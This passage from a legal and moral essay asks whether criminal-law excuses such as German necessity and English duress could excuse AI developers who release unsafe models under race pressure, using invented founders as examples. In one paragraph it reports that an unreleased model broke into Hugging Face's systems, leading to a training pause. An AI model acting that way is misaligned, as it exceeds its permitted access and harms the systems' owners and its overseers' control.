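Developers can also approach each other. In September 2026 Altman told *Fortune* that the industry needed to put egos and competition aside, and suggested that a coordinated plan might come soon (Oreskovic, 2026, *OpenAI's Sam Altman hints at pact with other AI companies*). On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI published *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026). While testing unreleased models, each company had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography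 that protects the internet. They told the American government first and are withholding their methods.

This is good evidence that two fierce competitors can handle a danger together and involve the authorities in time, but weaker evidence that they could agree to slow down. Keeping a method secret hurts a company little compared with delaying its best model. Free Press Journal's *Sam Altman Tells OpenAI Staff Company May Slow Cutting-Edge AI Development* notes that an industry-wide agreement to slow down could face challenges under antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors. That is an obstacle to a pact, but it would not stop Clara from reporting a dangerous model to the government on her own.

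A company can also stop. Kanchwala reported in *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* that OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training in August 2026. One of its unreleased models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and another, Astra, appeared close to a critical level of hacking ability. In April, Anthropic (2026) had clarified that it is also free to pause whenever it thinks this appropriate. These examples undermine any claim that competition leaves developers no choice, but they do not show that pausing averts the danger from a rival that continues in the meantime. A pause would have prevented the deaths that Clara's model caused, but she would say that she was worried about the deaths her competitor's model might cause.

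Developers have the strongest case that they had no other way out when their rival is abroad. An American authority cannot order a foreign company to stop training a model, although it can try to slow the company down by, for example, restricting chip exports. Anthropic recommends that countries harmonise their rules to avoid a race to the bottom, which suggests that they have not yet done so. German law makes some allowance for this difficulty. In its 2003 judgment, the BGH accepted that official help does not count as a way out if there are concrete reasons to doubt from the start that it would be effective. The court added that a person who faces a lasting danger need not settle for a measure that only postpones it. A pause that binds only American companies might just postpone the arrival of a dangerous foreign model.

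But Clara would still need concrete reasons, such as a warning that officials had ignored. Neither the general difficulty of international agreements nor a failure to ask would count. She would also have to explain how releasing an unsafe model at home would stop a developer abroad.

### Being wrong about a rival

Suppose Clara did not know that her competitor had postponed its release to fix the same flaw. If a sensible observer in her position would also have expected the release, most German writers would say the danger existed. If a sensible observer would have seen that no release was coming, Clara must rely on section 35(2), which covers mistaken belief, and she goes unpunished only if her mistake was unavoidable.

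Section 35(2) does not help a founder who was wrong about losing customers, because the loss would not have counted as a danger even if it had been real. It also does not help a founder who thinks the law excuses commercial desperation. Section 17 covers people who do not realise that they are acting unlawfully, so it would not help that founder either if she knew the release was forbidden and only expected to be excused.

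According to the BGH, whether a mistake about other ways out was avoidable depends on whether the person conscientiously examined them. How thoroughly she must examine them depends on how serious the offence is, how long she had, whether she could think calmly, and what kept her from seeing the true situation. The judges thought that it would count against the woman if she had had a long time to make enquiries and take advice, even after years of beatings.

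Most developers would do badly by this standard. They decide over weeks or months, with advice from lawyers and technical staff, and they are not under physical attack. Few decisions call for more thorough examination than one that might lead to many deaths. Clara could have telephoned her competitor, and if she feared it would lie, she could have asked a regulator to check.

Companies guard their plans closely, so a developer may have no way to find out whether its rivals are careless. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to know which of the situations in its appendix applies, and will have to use its best judgment. An honest mistake may be unavoidable. But a company also has an incentive to believe that its rivals are careless, since the belief allows it to carry on. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, GovAI's analysis of the February rewrite, reports that Anthropic cited a similar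 incentive as a justification for dropping its old rules: admitting that a model had become more dangerous could trigger costly safeguards or even a pause, so the company had a reason not to admit it. To make a conscientious examination, a company would have to correct for its incentive, perhaps by asking somebody outside the company to assess the evidence.

### Who would be on trial

The pleas are all made on behalf of a company, as "we", whereas German criminal courts punish only individuals. Under section 29 of the *Criminal Code*, in the translation published by juris, each participant is punished according to their own guilt, whatever the guilt of the others. Section 40 bases a fine on the offender's own daily net income. The limit is 30,000 euros a day, normally for at most 360 days, so the maximum fine is usually 10.8 million euros. The authorities can fine a company for offences by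 its managers under a separate law on regulatory offences.

A company has no body to injure or children to protect, and it cannot panic, so a court applying the excuse would have to look at the people inside it one at a time. The engineer who switched off a filter might say that Clara ordered it, and Clara that her investors would have replaced her. The investors might say that a competitor would have taken the market. Each of them would be describing the loss of a job or money, not a danger to life, limb or liberty, even though their statements together make the race seem impossible to resist.

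### The rule as a moral model

Section 35 would not excuse a developer on these facts, or probably on any realistic ones, so a court would never reach the exception for self-caused danger. The rule can still serve as a moral model for judging how much blame developers deserve when they plead competitive pressure, but some of its elements have to be relaxed for that purpose.

| Element | Section 35 | Moral model |
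|---|---|---|
| What the person did | An unlawful act | Any act that puts others at serious risk, even if it is legal |
| What was in danger | Life, limb or liberty | The same |
| Who was in danger | The person, a relative or someone close | Anyone |
| When | A present danger | A foreseeable danger that one can avert only by acting now |
| Other ways out | None, after a conscientious examination | The same |
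| Who may plead it | An individual | Also a company, judged by what its leaders knew and did |

The first change is unavoidable because most of what happens in an AI race breaks no criminal law. Extending the model to strangers is a smaller change than it may seem, since the Austrian excuse already covers people who act to protect them. The change in timing is the riskiest, because somebody can foresee a danger in almost any technology. That change should therefore apply only if there is specific evidence about a rival, not just a general belief that someone will be reckless.

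The protected interests should stay as they are. If lost business counted as a danger, any company with competitors could plead necessity. The requirement to look for other ways to avoid the danger should also stay, because developers have far more time and better advice than the defendants who pleaded the excuse in the German cases.

If the model is extended to strangers, it seems fair to hold the developer to part of section 34's stricter standard and require evidence that people are safer because the company went ahead. German law lets Max save himself at Lena's expense because he is terrified, and does not require that the world be better off. A developer who claims to be acting for humanity is not terrified in that way and relies on the good that the act will do, which is the reasoning behind section 34. OpenAI's clause already contains a modest version of this safety test, since the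 company may weaken its safeguards in response to a rival only if the overall risk of severe harm does not meaningfully increase.

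## How the rules would judge developers who helped start an AI race

Competitive pressure is rarely a present danger that a developer has no other way to avert, so a German court would probably never ask who caused it. If the pressure did meet every other condition of an excuse, the court would have to decide whether a developer who helped create the race loses that excuse.

Whether the rules would excuse a developer who helped to create the danger depends on how they did so, as three invented examples show. Like Clara, each developer released a model with weak safeguards because a careless competitor was about to release a similar one. Each feared for their own life as well as everyone else's. Somebody then used the model to make a pathogen that killed several people.

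Viktor wanted to make as much money as possible while his company was ahead. Five years ago he released a model before his staff had finished testing it, and announced that he would spend ten times as much on the next one. His safety staff had warned him in a memo that competitors would probably cut their own testing in response, and that his company would later have to release unsafe models to keep up. He read the memo before going ahead, and both predictions came true.

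Helen left a large AI company because she thought it careless, and founded a competitor because she believed the field would be safer with careful people leading it. Before she started, she wrote that another strong company might increase the pressure on everyone, and she decided the risk was worth taking. Her company did increase the pressure.

Oskar published a new method of forecasting the weather. Two years later, other people discovered that it also made general-purpose AI models far cheaper to train, which no expert had suspected. Dozens of companies rushed to build such models, and some entered the market where Oskar's small software company already operated.

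### What writers on AI racing say about responsibility

Work published in 2025 and 2026 mostly discusses racing as a matter of strategy or ethics. People who favour racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match the most competent humans at most cognitive tasks, often assume that each side does better by racing, whatever the other does. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) objects that racing makes opponents more likely to race. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) similarly argues that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence and that the United States should avoid provoking a race.

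*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) gives this some support. In the experiment, people competed in a simplified race in which they could develop a technology safely or unsafely. Their choices depended partly on their opponent's earlier choices, and players who had fallen behind were more inclined to choose the unsafe option. Companies may behave differently from players in a game, but if they behave at all similarly, a company that pulls ahead should expect its rivals to take more risks, as Viktor's staff did.

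*AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) comes closer to a moral version of the self-caused danger rule. It concerns an imaginary company that might mistreat digital copies of human brains for fear of losing a race. If every company reasoned this way, together they would create the competition they feared, which would be weaker if none did. The leading company also has a special burden not to contribute to such a race. The same argument applies to Viktor, whose company was in the lead.

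None of these works applies the law of excuse to AI developers, so the verdicts below are analogies from the legal rules and are not the views of any court or legal scholar.

### The verdicts

In the German rows of the table, "caused" means that the developer may lose the excuse, in which case the court may reduce the sentence.

| Rule | Viktor (profit) | Helen (safer competitor) | Oskar (weather research) |
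|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, bare causation | Caused | Caused | Caused |
| Germany, intention or negligence | Caused | Caused, if she accepted the possible conflict | Not caused |
| Germany, no sufficient reason | Caused | Depends on her reason | Not caused |
| Germany, personal blame | Caused | Depends on how carefully she judged | Not caused |
| Austria, section 10(2) | No excuse | Depends on whether the law recognises her reason | Excused |
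| Spain, article 20.5 | Probably a full defence | Probably a full defence | Full defence |
| Switzerland, article 18 | Probably a reduced sentence | Excused or reduced sentence | Excused |
| England, *Hasan* by analogy | No defence | No defence | Full defence |
| Model Penal Code, section 2.09, by analogy | No defence | Probably a defence, at least to the graver charge | Full defence |

Oskar would lose the excuse only if causing the danger were enough by itself to rule it out, and German writers reject that reading. His paper helped cause the race in the same way that Eva's choice of path helped cause her to meet the landslide.

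Few researchers could rely on his example today. In September 2026, an Anthropic researcher resigned and accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) notes that others had left such companies with similar warnings before. This time, key staff still at Anthropic publicly endorsed the view that the companies may be racing towards catastrophe. Someone who now publishes a cheaper way to train general-purpose models can hardly be surprised if competitors use it to go faster.

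Viktor cannot claim the excuse under any German reading of the rule. Profit was not a sufficient reason to skip the tests after he had read the memo, though it is a good reason to run a company, just as pleasure is a good reason to sail. Hefendehl applies a stricter test, which denies the excuse only if the person could have foreseen the need to harm others. Viktor could have foreseen it, because he had read in the memo that his own company would end up releasing unsafe models.

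The Austrian verdict on Viktor depends on his having read the memo, because section 10(2) applies only to people who knowingly exposed themselves to the danger. If he had told his staff to stop sending him such memos, he might have kept the excuse. This gap matters more for companies than for sailors, because the head of a company can often arrange not to learn of a danger. Austrian administrative law is stricter. A ruling published by Jusline requires that the person was not at fault for the predicament, and deliberate ignorance would probably count as fault. The ruling also excludes economic harm that does not directly threaten a person's livelihood.

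The result for Viktor under Spanish law is the hardest to justify. He meant to get ahead of his competitors, not to create an emergency, so on the majority view he did not intentionally provoke one and keeps the full defence. He would have only a partial defence if the court followed the writers who treat an emergency as intentionally provoked when the person foresaw and accepted it.

In the sailing case, Sánchez Dafauce would answer this leniency by convicting Max for his negligence on the jetty. Convicting Viktor for his earlier conduct would be much harder. Max's carelessness led to Lena's death within hours and through his own actions, whereas Viktor's early release led to the deaths only after five years of decisions by his competitors, their investors and himself. If a court could not connect the release to the deaths, he might escape punishment altogether.

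Under article 18 of the Swiss code, the result depends on whether one could reasonably expect Viktor to give up his life, which is a lot to ask. But a Swiss judge can take his greed into account only here, and would probably do so by convicting him and reducing his sentence. Helen's motives give her a better chance of a complete excuse.

Under the German reading based on intention or negligence, Helen has the same difficulty as Max on the rescue trip. If she seriously thought that the pressure might one day force her to release an unsafe model, and she accepted this, she created the conflict intentionally, however good her reason was. She could reply that she expected pressure on other companies and never imagined giving in to it herself. That might show that she didn't create the conflict intentionally, but she would still have been negligent if a sensible founder would have seen that the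 pressure could affect her too.

Helen's reason would probably not help her in England. The House of Lords wrote the *Hasan* rule for people who associate with criminals, but her competitors are lawful companies that threaten nobody. If judges extended the rule to anyone who voluntarily joins a dangerous competition, foreseeable pressure would be enough to defeat the defence. Oskar could still use the defence, because he did not choose to join the competition.

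The Model Penal Code treats Helen better for two reasons. A person loses the defence completely only by recklessly entering a situation in which duress was probable, and she thought only that the pressure might increase. The Code also defines recklessness as consciously disregarding a substantial and *unjustifiable* risk, so a jury could consider her reason for taking the risk. If the jury thought a reasonable founder would have realised the pressure was probable, she would be negligent. She would then have a defence to manslaughter, which requires recklessness, but not to negligent homicide. Viktor has neither argument, because his staff told him what would probably happen and he had no good reason for ignoring them.

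### Whether "to make it safer" is a sufficient reason

Helen's result varies more across the rules than Viktor's or Oskar's, and under several it depends on whether she had a good enough reason to add to the pressure.

Helen's case differs from Max and Lena's, although she would like to be compared with them. They had one life jacket between them when they went to rescue a family, but the family was already in danger and the trip did not make the storm worse. Helen acted on a prediction about what other companies would do, and she intensified the race by entering it. To have a sufficient reason, she needed grounds for thinking that a careful company at the front would prevent more harm than the extra competition would cause.

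The evidence from real companies is mixed. Anthropic argues that a developer at the front can do safety research that it could not do from behind. Zarkesh, who joined Anthropic in October 2024 and led an internal research infrastructure team, left about three months before publishing *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (2026), partly from doubt that the company's existence had made the world better off.

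Zarkesh thinks Anthropic's founders were sincere, and credits the company with doing valuable AI safety research, setting precedents on transparency, and delaying its next large training run. But Zarkesh also thinks the company has accelerated the race significantly by advancing the most capable models, putting pressure on OpenAI and Google, and helping Chinese developers through distillation (training a model on the outputs of a better one).

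This is one person's judgment, and the letter does not measure how fast the field would have moved without Anthropic, which would be very hard to do. But the doubt deserves some weight because Zarkesh once believed in the company's reasoning and knows it well. It shows that good intentions are not enough to settle the matter, though a founder in Helen's position could still be right.

A second difficulty is that anyone could give the same reason. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, the researchers who founded Anthropic had left OpenAI because its pace alarmed them. Anyone who now thinks Anthropic is moving too fast could start another company on the same grounds. If a court accepted the reason each time, it could excuse a series of companies, each of which had made the race a little faster.

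Helen might add that if she had not entered, someone worse would have taken her place. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) points out that anyone who argues this way is also saying, as a matter of logic, that they will do the thing themselves if nobody else does. Few people would accept that about building a nuclear bomb. The accurate claim is that someone else *might*. If a careless company would certainly have taken Helen's place, her entry added little pressure and may have done some good. But if one only might have, she added a definite competitor where there might have been none.

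Helen is badly placed to judge whether her own reason was good enough. Zarkesh says Anthropic has an incentive to think poorly of its competitors, because the more it trusts them, the harder it is to defend its own speed on safety grounds. Zarkesh also reports seeing the full extent of this bias in their own thinking only after leaving.

On the German reading, a court decides by asking what a sensible person would have thought when Helen founded the company. This protects her from being judged in hindsight, since the race may have gone badly even though her decision was reasonable at the time. But judges know little about the AI industry, and many of the experts who could advise them work or have worked for one of the companies.

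Section 10(2) of the Austrian code, in JUSLINE's text, requires a reason that the legal system recognises, which makes the decision a little less personal. The law certainly recognises saving lives as a reason for taking risks, but it is less clear that it recognises a private person's plan to save lives by joining a race. The law allows people to found companies, but that doesn't settle the question, because it also allowed Max to sail without a life jacket and that permission did not help him.

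It would be fairest to accept Helen's reason only if she had specific evidence when she entered, asked people with no stake in the company to check it, and took steps to limit the pressure she added. She could, for example, have promised not to release any model more capable than the best one already on the market. A founder who did all this has a good claim to be excused even if she turned out to be wrong, unlike one who merely believed that she was more careful than other people.

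Even a good reason for entering the race may not help Helen with what she did later. She founded the company because she thought she would resist pressure that made others careless, and then she gave in to it. Her reason for entering depended on her staying careful, whereas Max's reason for the rescue trip did not depend on his never taking Lena's jacket. She is a little like the firefighter, who took a job that involves resisting fear and so cannot easily plead it. A German court probably would not find a special legal relationship here, because Helen holds no position that gives her such a duty to the public. But she did invite people to rely on her care, and that matters morally.

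Her one good answer would be that her model was still considerably safer than the competitor's, so she was still doing what she had set out to do, though less well than she had hoped. The court would need to compare the two models as well as ask whether she had lowered her own standards.

### Pressure without a threat

Nobody in an AI race orders a competitor to release an unsafe model. This counts against using duress as the analogy, because the Model Penal Code requires unlawful force and the *Hasan* rule concerns only the people a defendant chose to associate with. Under section 35, the danger can come from any source, and a person can cause it by starting a race just as they can by forgetting a life jacket.

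The German excuse does not cover people who act for strangers, so a developer who claims to have acted for humanity cannot use it. The Austrian and Swiss excuses have no such limit, so the limit is not essential to the civil-law approach.

Extending the excuse to strangers creates another problem. On the prevailing German view, Max keeps the excuse if he takes Lena's jacket for his daughter Mia, even though he put Mia in danger, because she should not suffer for his mistake. Viktor could likewise argue that the public should not die because he started the race out of greed. If this argument worked, the self-caused danger rule would never apply to developers who say they acted for others, as many do.

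The argument is weaker for Viktor than for Max. Lena was safe until Max took her jacket, and Mia would certainly have drowned without it. Viktor's model endangers the same public he says he is protecting, so he has helped only if the public is safer overall. If good evidence shows that it is, he has something close to a plea of justifying necessity, and German judges would treat his earlier fault as one factor in the balance. That seems acceptable, because we should want even Viktor to prevent a pandemic if he can, and we can still blame him for starting the race. Without such evidence, his claim to be protecting others should not restore an excuse he would otherwise lose.

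### A clear rule or the right question

A critic of the German rule could point out that after fifty years lawyers still do not agree on what "caused" means, and that the BGH has barely addressed it. Austrian judges have decided more cases, but mainly about smugglers, deserters and others whose trouble began with a crime, whereas building AI models is lawful. *Hasan* is clearer. If an English court extended it to AI developers, a founder could work out in advance that she would have no defence if she joined a race and later gave in to pressure that she ought to have foreseen. This predictability matters for companies because they plan ahead and take legal advice.

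Despite the uncertainty in German law, Viktor's outcome is the same under every reading, and Oskar's is the same under every reading that anyone defends. Helen's outcome depends on the reading, and her case is hard for reasons unrelated to the drafting of section 35.

The English rule avoids the difficulty because it applies regardless of why people joined. That works for gangs, which people rarely have a good reason to join, but less well for an industry that also does useful research and that some people enter to make it safer. If English judges added an exception for good reasons, they would have to decide what counts as one, and the rule would become about as uncertain as the German one.

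Uncertainty also does less harm in a moral model than in a criminal statute, because people need to know in advance what could send them to prison. When we judge how much blame a developer deserves, asking why they entered the race is more important than having a quick answer.

The Model Penal Code is a stronger alternative than *Hasan* here. It denies the duress defense only if duress was probable and the risk was unjustifiable, so it considers both the size of the risk and the reason for taking it. It would give sensible results for all three developers if one could ignore its requirement of unlawful force.

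### Reducing blame without removing it

German courts can hold that someone should have borne a danger and still reduce the sentence. This would change less for an AI developer convicted of negligent killing than it does for Max, because the maximum would fall from five years to three years and nine months, and a court can impose a fine with or without the reduction. An English judge sentencing for manslaughter also has no minimum sentence to impose and can take the pressure into account. The two systems might therefore punish Helen similarly, although only German law has a special rule for her situation.

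The German approach is more useful for thinking about blame than English duress, which does not allow for degrees. Under the German approach, we can say that Helen deserves some blame for the deaths, that Viktor deserves more, and that both were under real pressure when they released their models.

American law shows that a common-law system can do better. The Model Penal Code would let a jury convict a negligent founder of the less serious homicide offence, which describes her fault more accurately than a lower sentence for the more serious offence. But it gives a reckless founder no reduction. Whether that is a defect depends on one's view of Viktor. A German judge could also refuse him any reduction, so the two approaches differ mainly for people who were reckless but had a sympathetic reason, such as a researcher who ignored warnings because she was desperate to cure a disease.

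### A race that many people started

Every developer can say that many others helped start the race. Transformer's article describes how company leaders, investors, defence contractors, think tanks and officials in two American administrations all promoted the idea of a race with China. The day after attending Donald Trump's inauguration in 2025, the head of Scale AI took out a full-page newspaper advertisement telling the new president that America must win the "AI War". *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) explains how developers can each respond reasonably to their own circumstances and still produce a less safe result together, though it adds that competition does not always reduce safety. If each person contributed only a tiny share, it may seem unfair to deny any of them the excuse.

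Under German criminal law, a person can be a cause of something without being its only cause, even if somebody else would have caused it otherwise. A poisoner has no defence in showing that another enemy was ready to shoot the victim. But the size of a person's contribution can affect what it was reasonable to expect of them and how much a court reduces their sentence. Viktor led the field and changed its pace, while a late entrant with a weak model may have changed almost nothing.

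Even so, nobody can say how much of today's pressure on Helen comes from her own decision five or ten years ago. The English rule has an advantage here, because the prosecution has to prove only that the defendant joined the gang, not that he made it more dangerous. The German reading based on sufficient reason can work similarly, since it depends on whether someone *entered* a situation that could foreseeably become an emergency. Helen entered a race she knew was dangerous, and a court using this reading would not need to calculate how much she added to the danger.

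With so many participants, some may also have helped create a belief in a race that did not exist. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) argues that the contest with China is not a race and is not worth running. Transformer's article notes that China's main plan for using AI across its economy does not mention AGI. It also repeats a *New Yorker* report that Altman told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun an enormous AGI project, and that OpenAI needed billions in government funding to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch.

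A developer who fears a race that does not exist is making a mistake, so section 35(2) would apply and the outcome would depend on whether the mistake was avoidable. If developers promoted the belief themselves to win contracts or avoid regulation, that should count heavily against them. The belief could also become true. If American companies hurry because they expect China to race, China has more reason to start.

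### Years of choices

The law of necessity deals mostly with short emergencies. Max made one mistake on the jetty and one decision in the water. A developer in a race decides again and again whether to raise more money, train a larger model or release one early, and each decision changes the pressure it faces at the next. By Zarkesh's account, Anthropic was at first unsure whether to work on more capable models. It then planned to stay near the front without speeding the field up, and later came to think it desirable to push forward. It is hard to say which of these steps was the "entry" and which was the emergency.

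This is the most serious objection to using section 35 as a model, and it also applies to duress. English law deals with part of it, because the *Hasan* rule covers people who remain associated with criminals as well as those who join them. In Germany, the BGH held that a woman had not caused the danger by staying with her violent husband. A developer could try to rely on that decision, but a company that stays in a profitable market has little in common with a woman who stayed out of fear. Austrian judges refused the excuse to a drug courier who continued a delivery out of fear of the people behind it. That case is closer to the developer's, although the delivery was a crime from the start.

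The German test is best adapted by treating every major decision to speed up as a new entry and asking whether the developer had sufficient reason for it. Oskar was blameless when he published his paper. If he watches the race for two years and then borrows heavily to train a much larger model, he knows what Viktor knew, and his excuse depends on his reasons for training it. Conversely, if Viktor spends those years trying to slow the race down, his old memo should count less against him.

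Because developers make repeated choices, they have time to reduce the danger they helped to create, which Max did not have in the water. German law requires people who unlawfully endanger others to try to prevent the harm, and it seems right to expect a similar effort from people who helped to start a race. Zarkesh regards OpenAI's decision to publish data on how well its models predict text as a real step towards an agreement on pace, because companies normally guard such figures and OpenAI had no assurance that competitors would publish theirs. Zarkesh also suspects that OpenAI may favour a limit based on these figures because it would suit OpenAI. That would give a competitor reason to propose a better measure. A competitor who ignored the offer, sped up, and later pleaded the pressure of the race would have a much weaker excuse than before.
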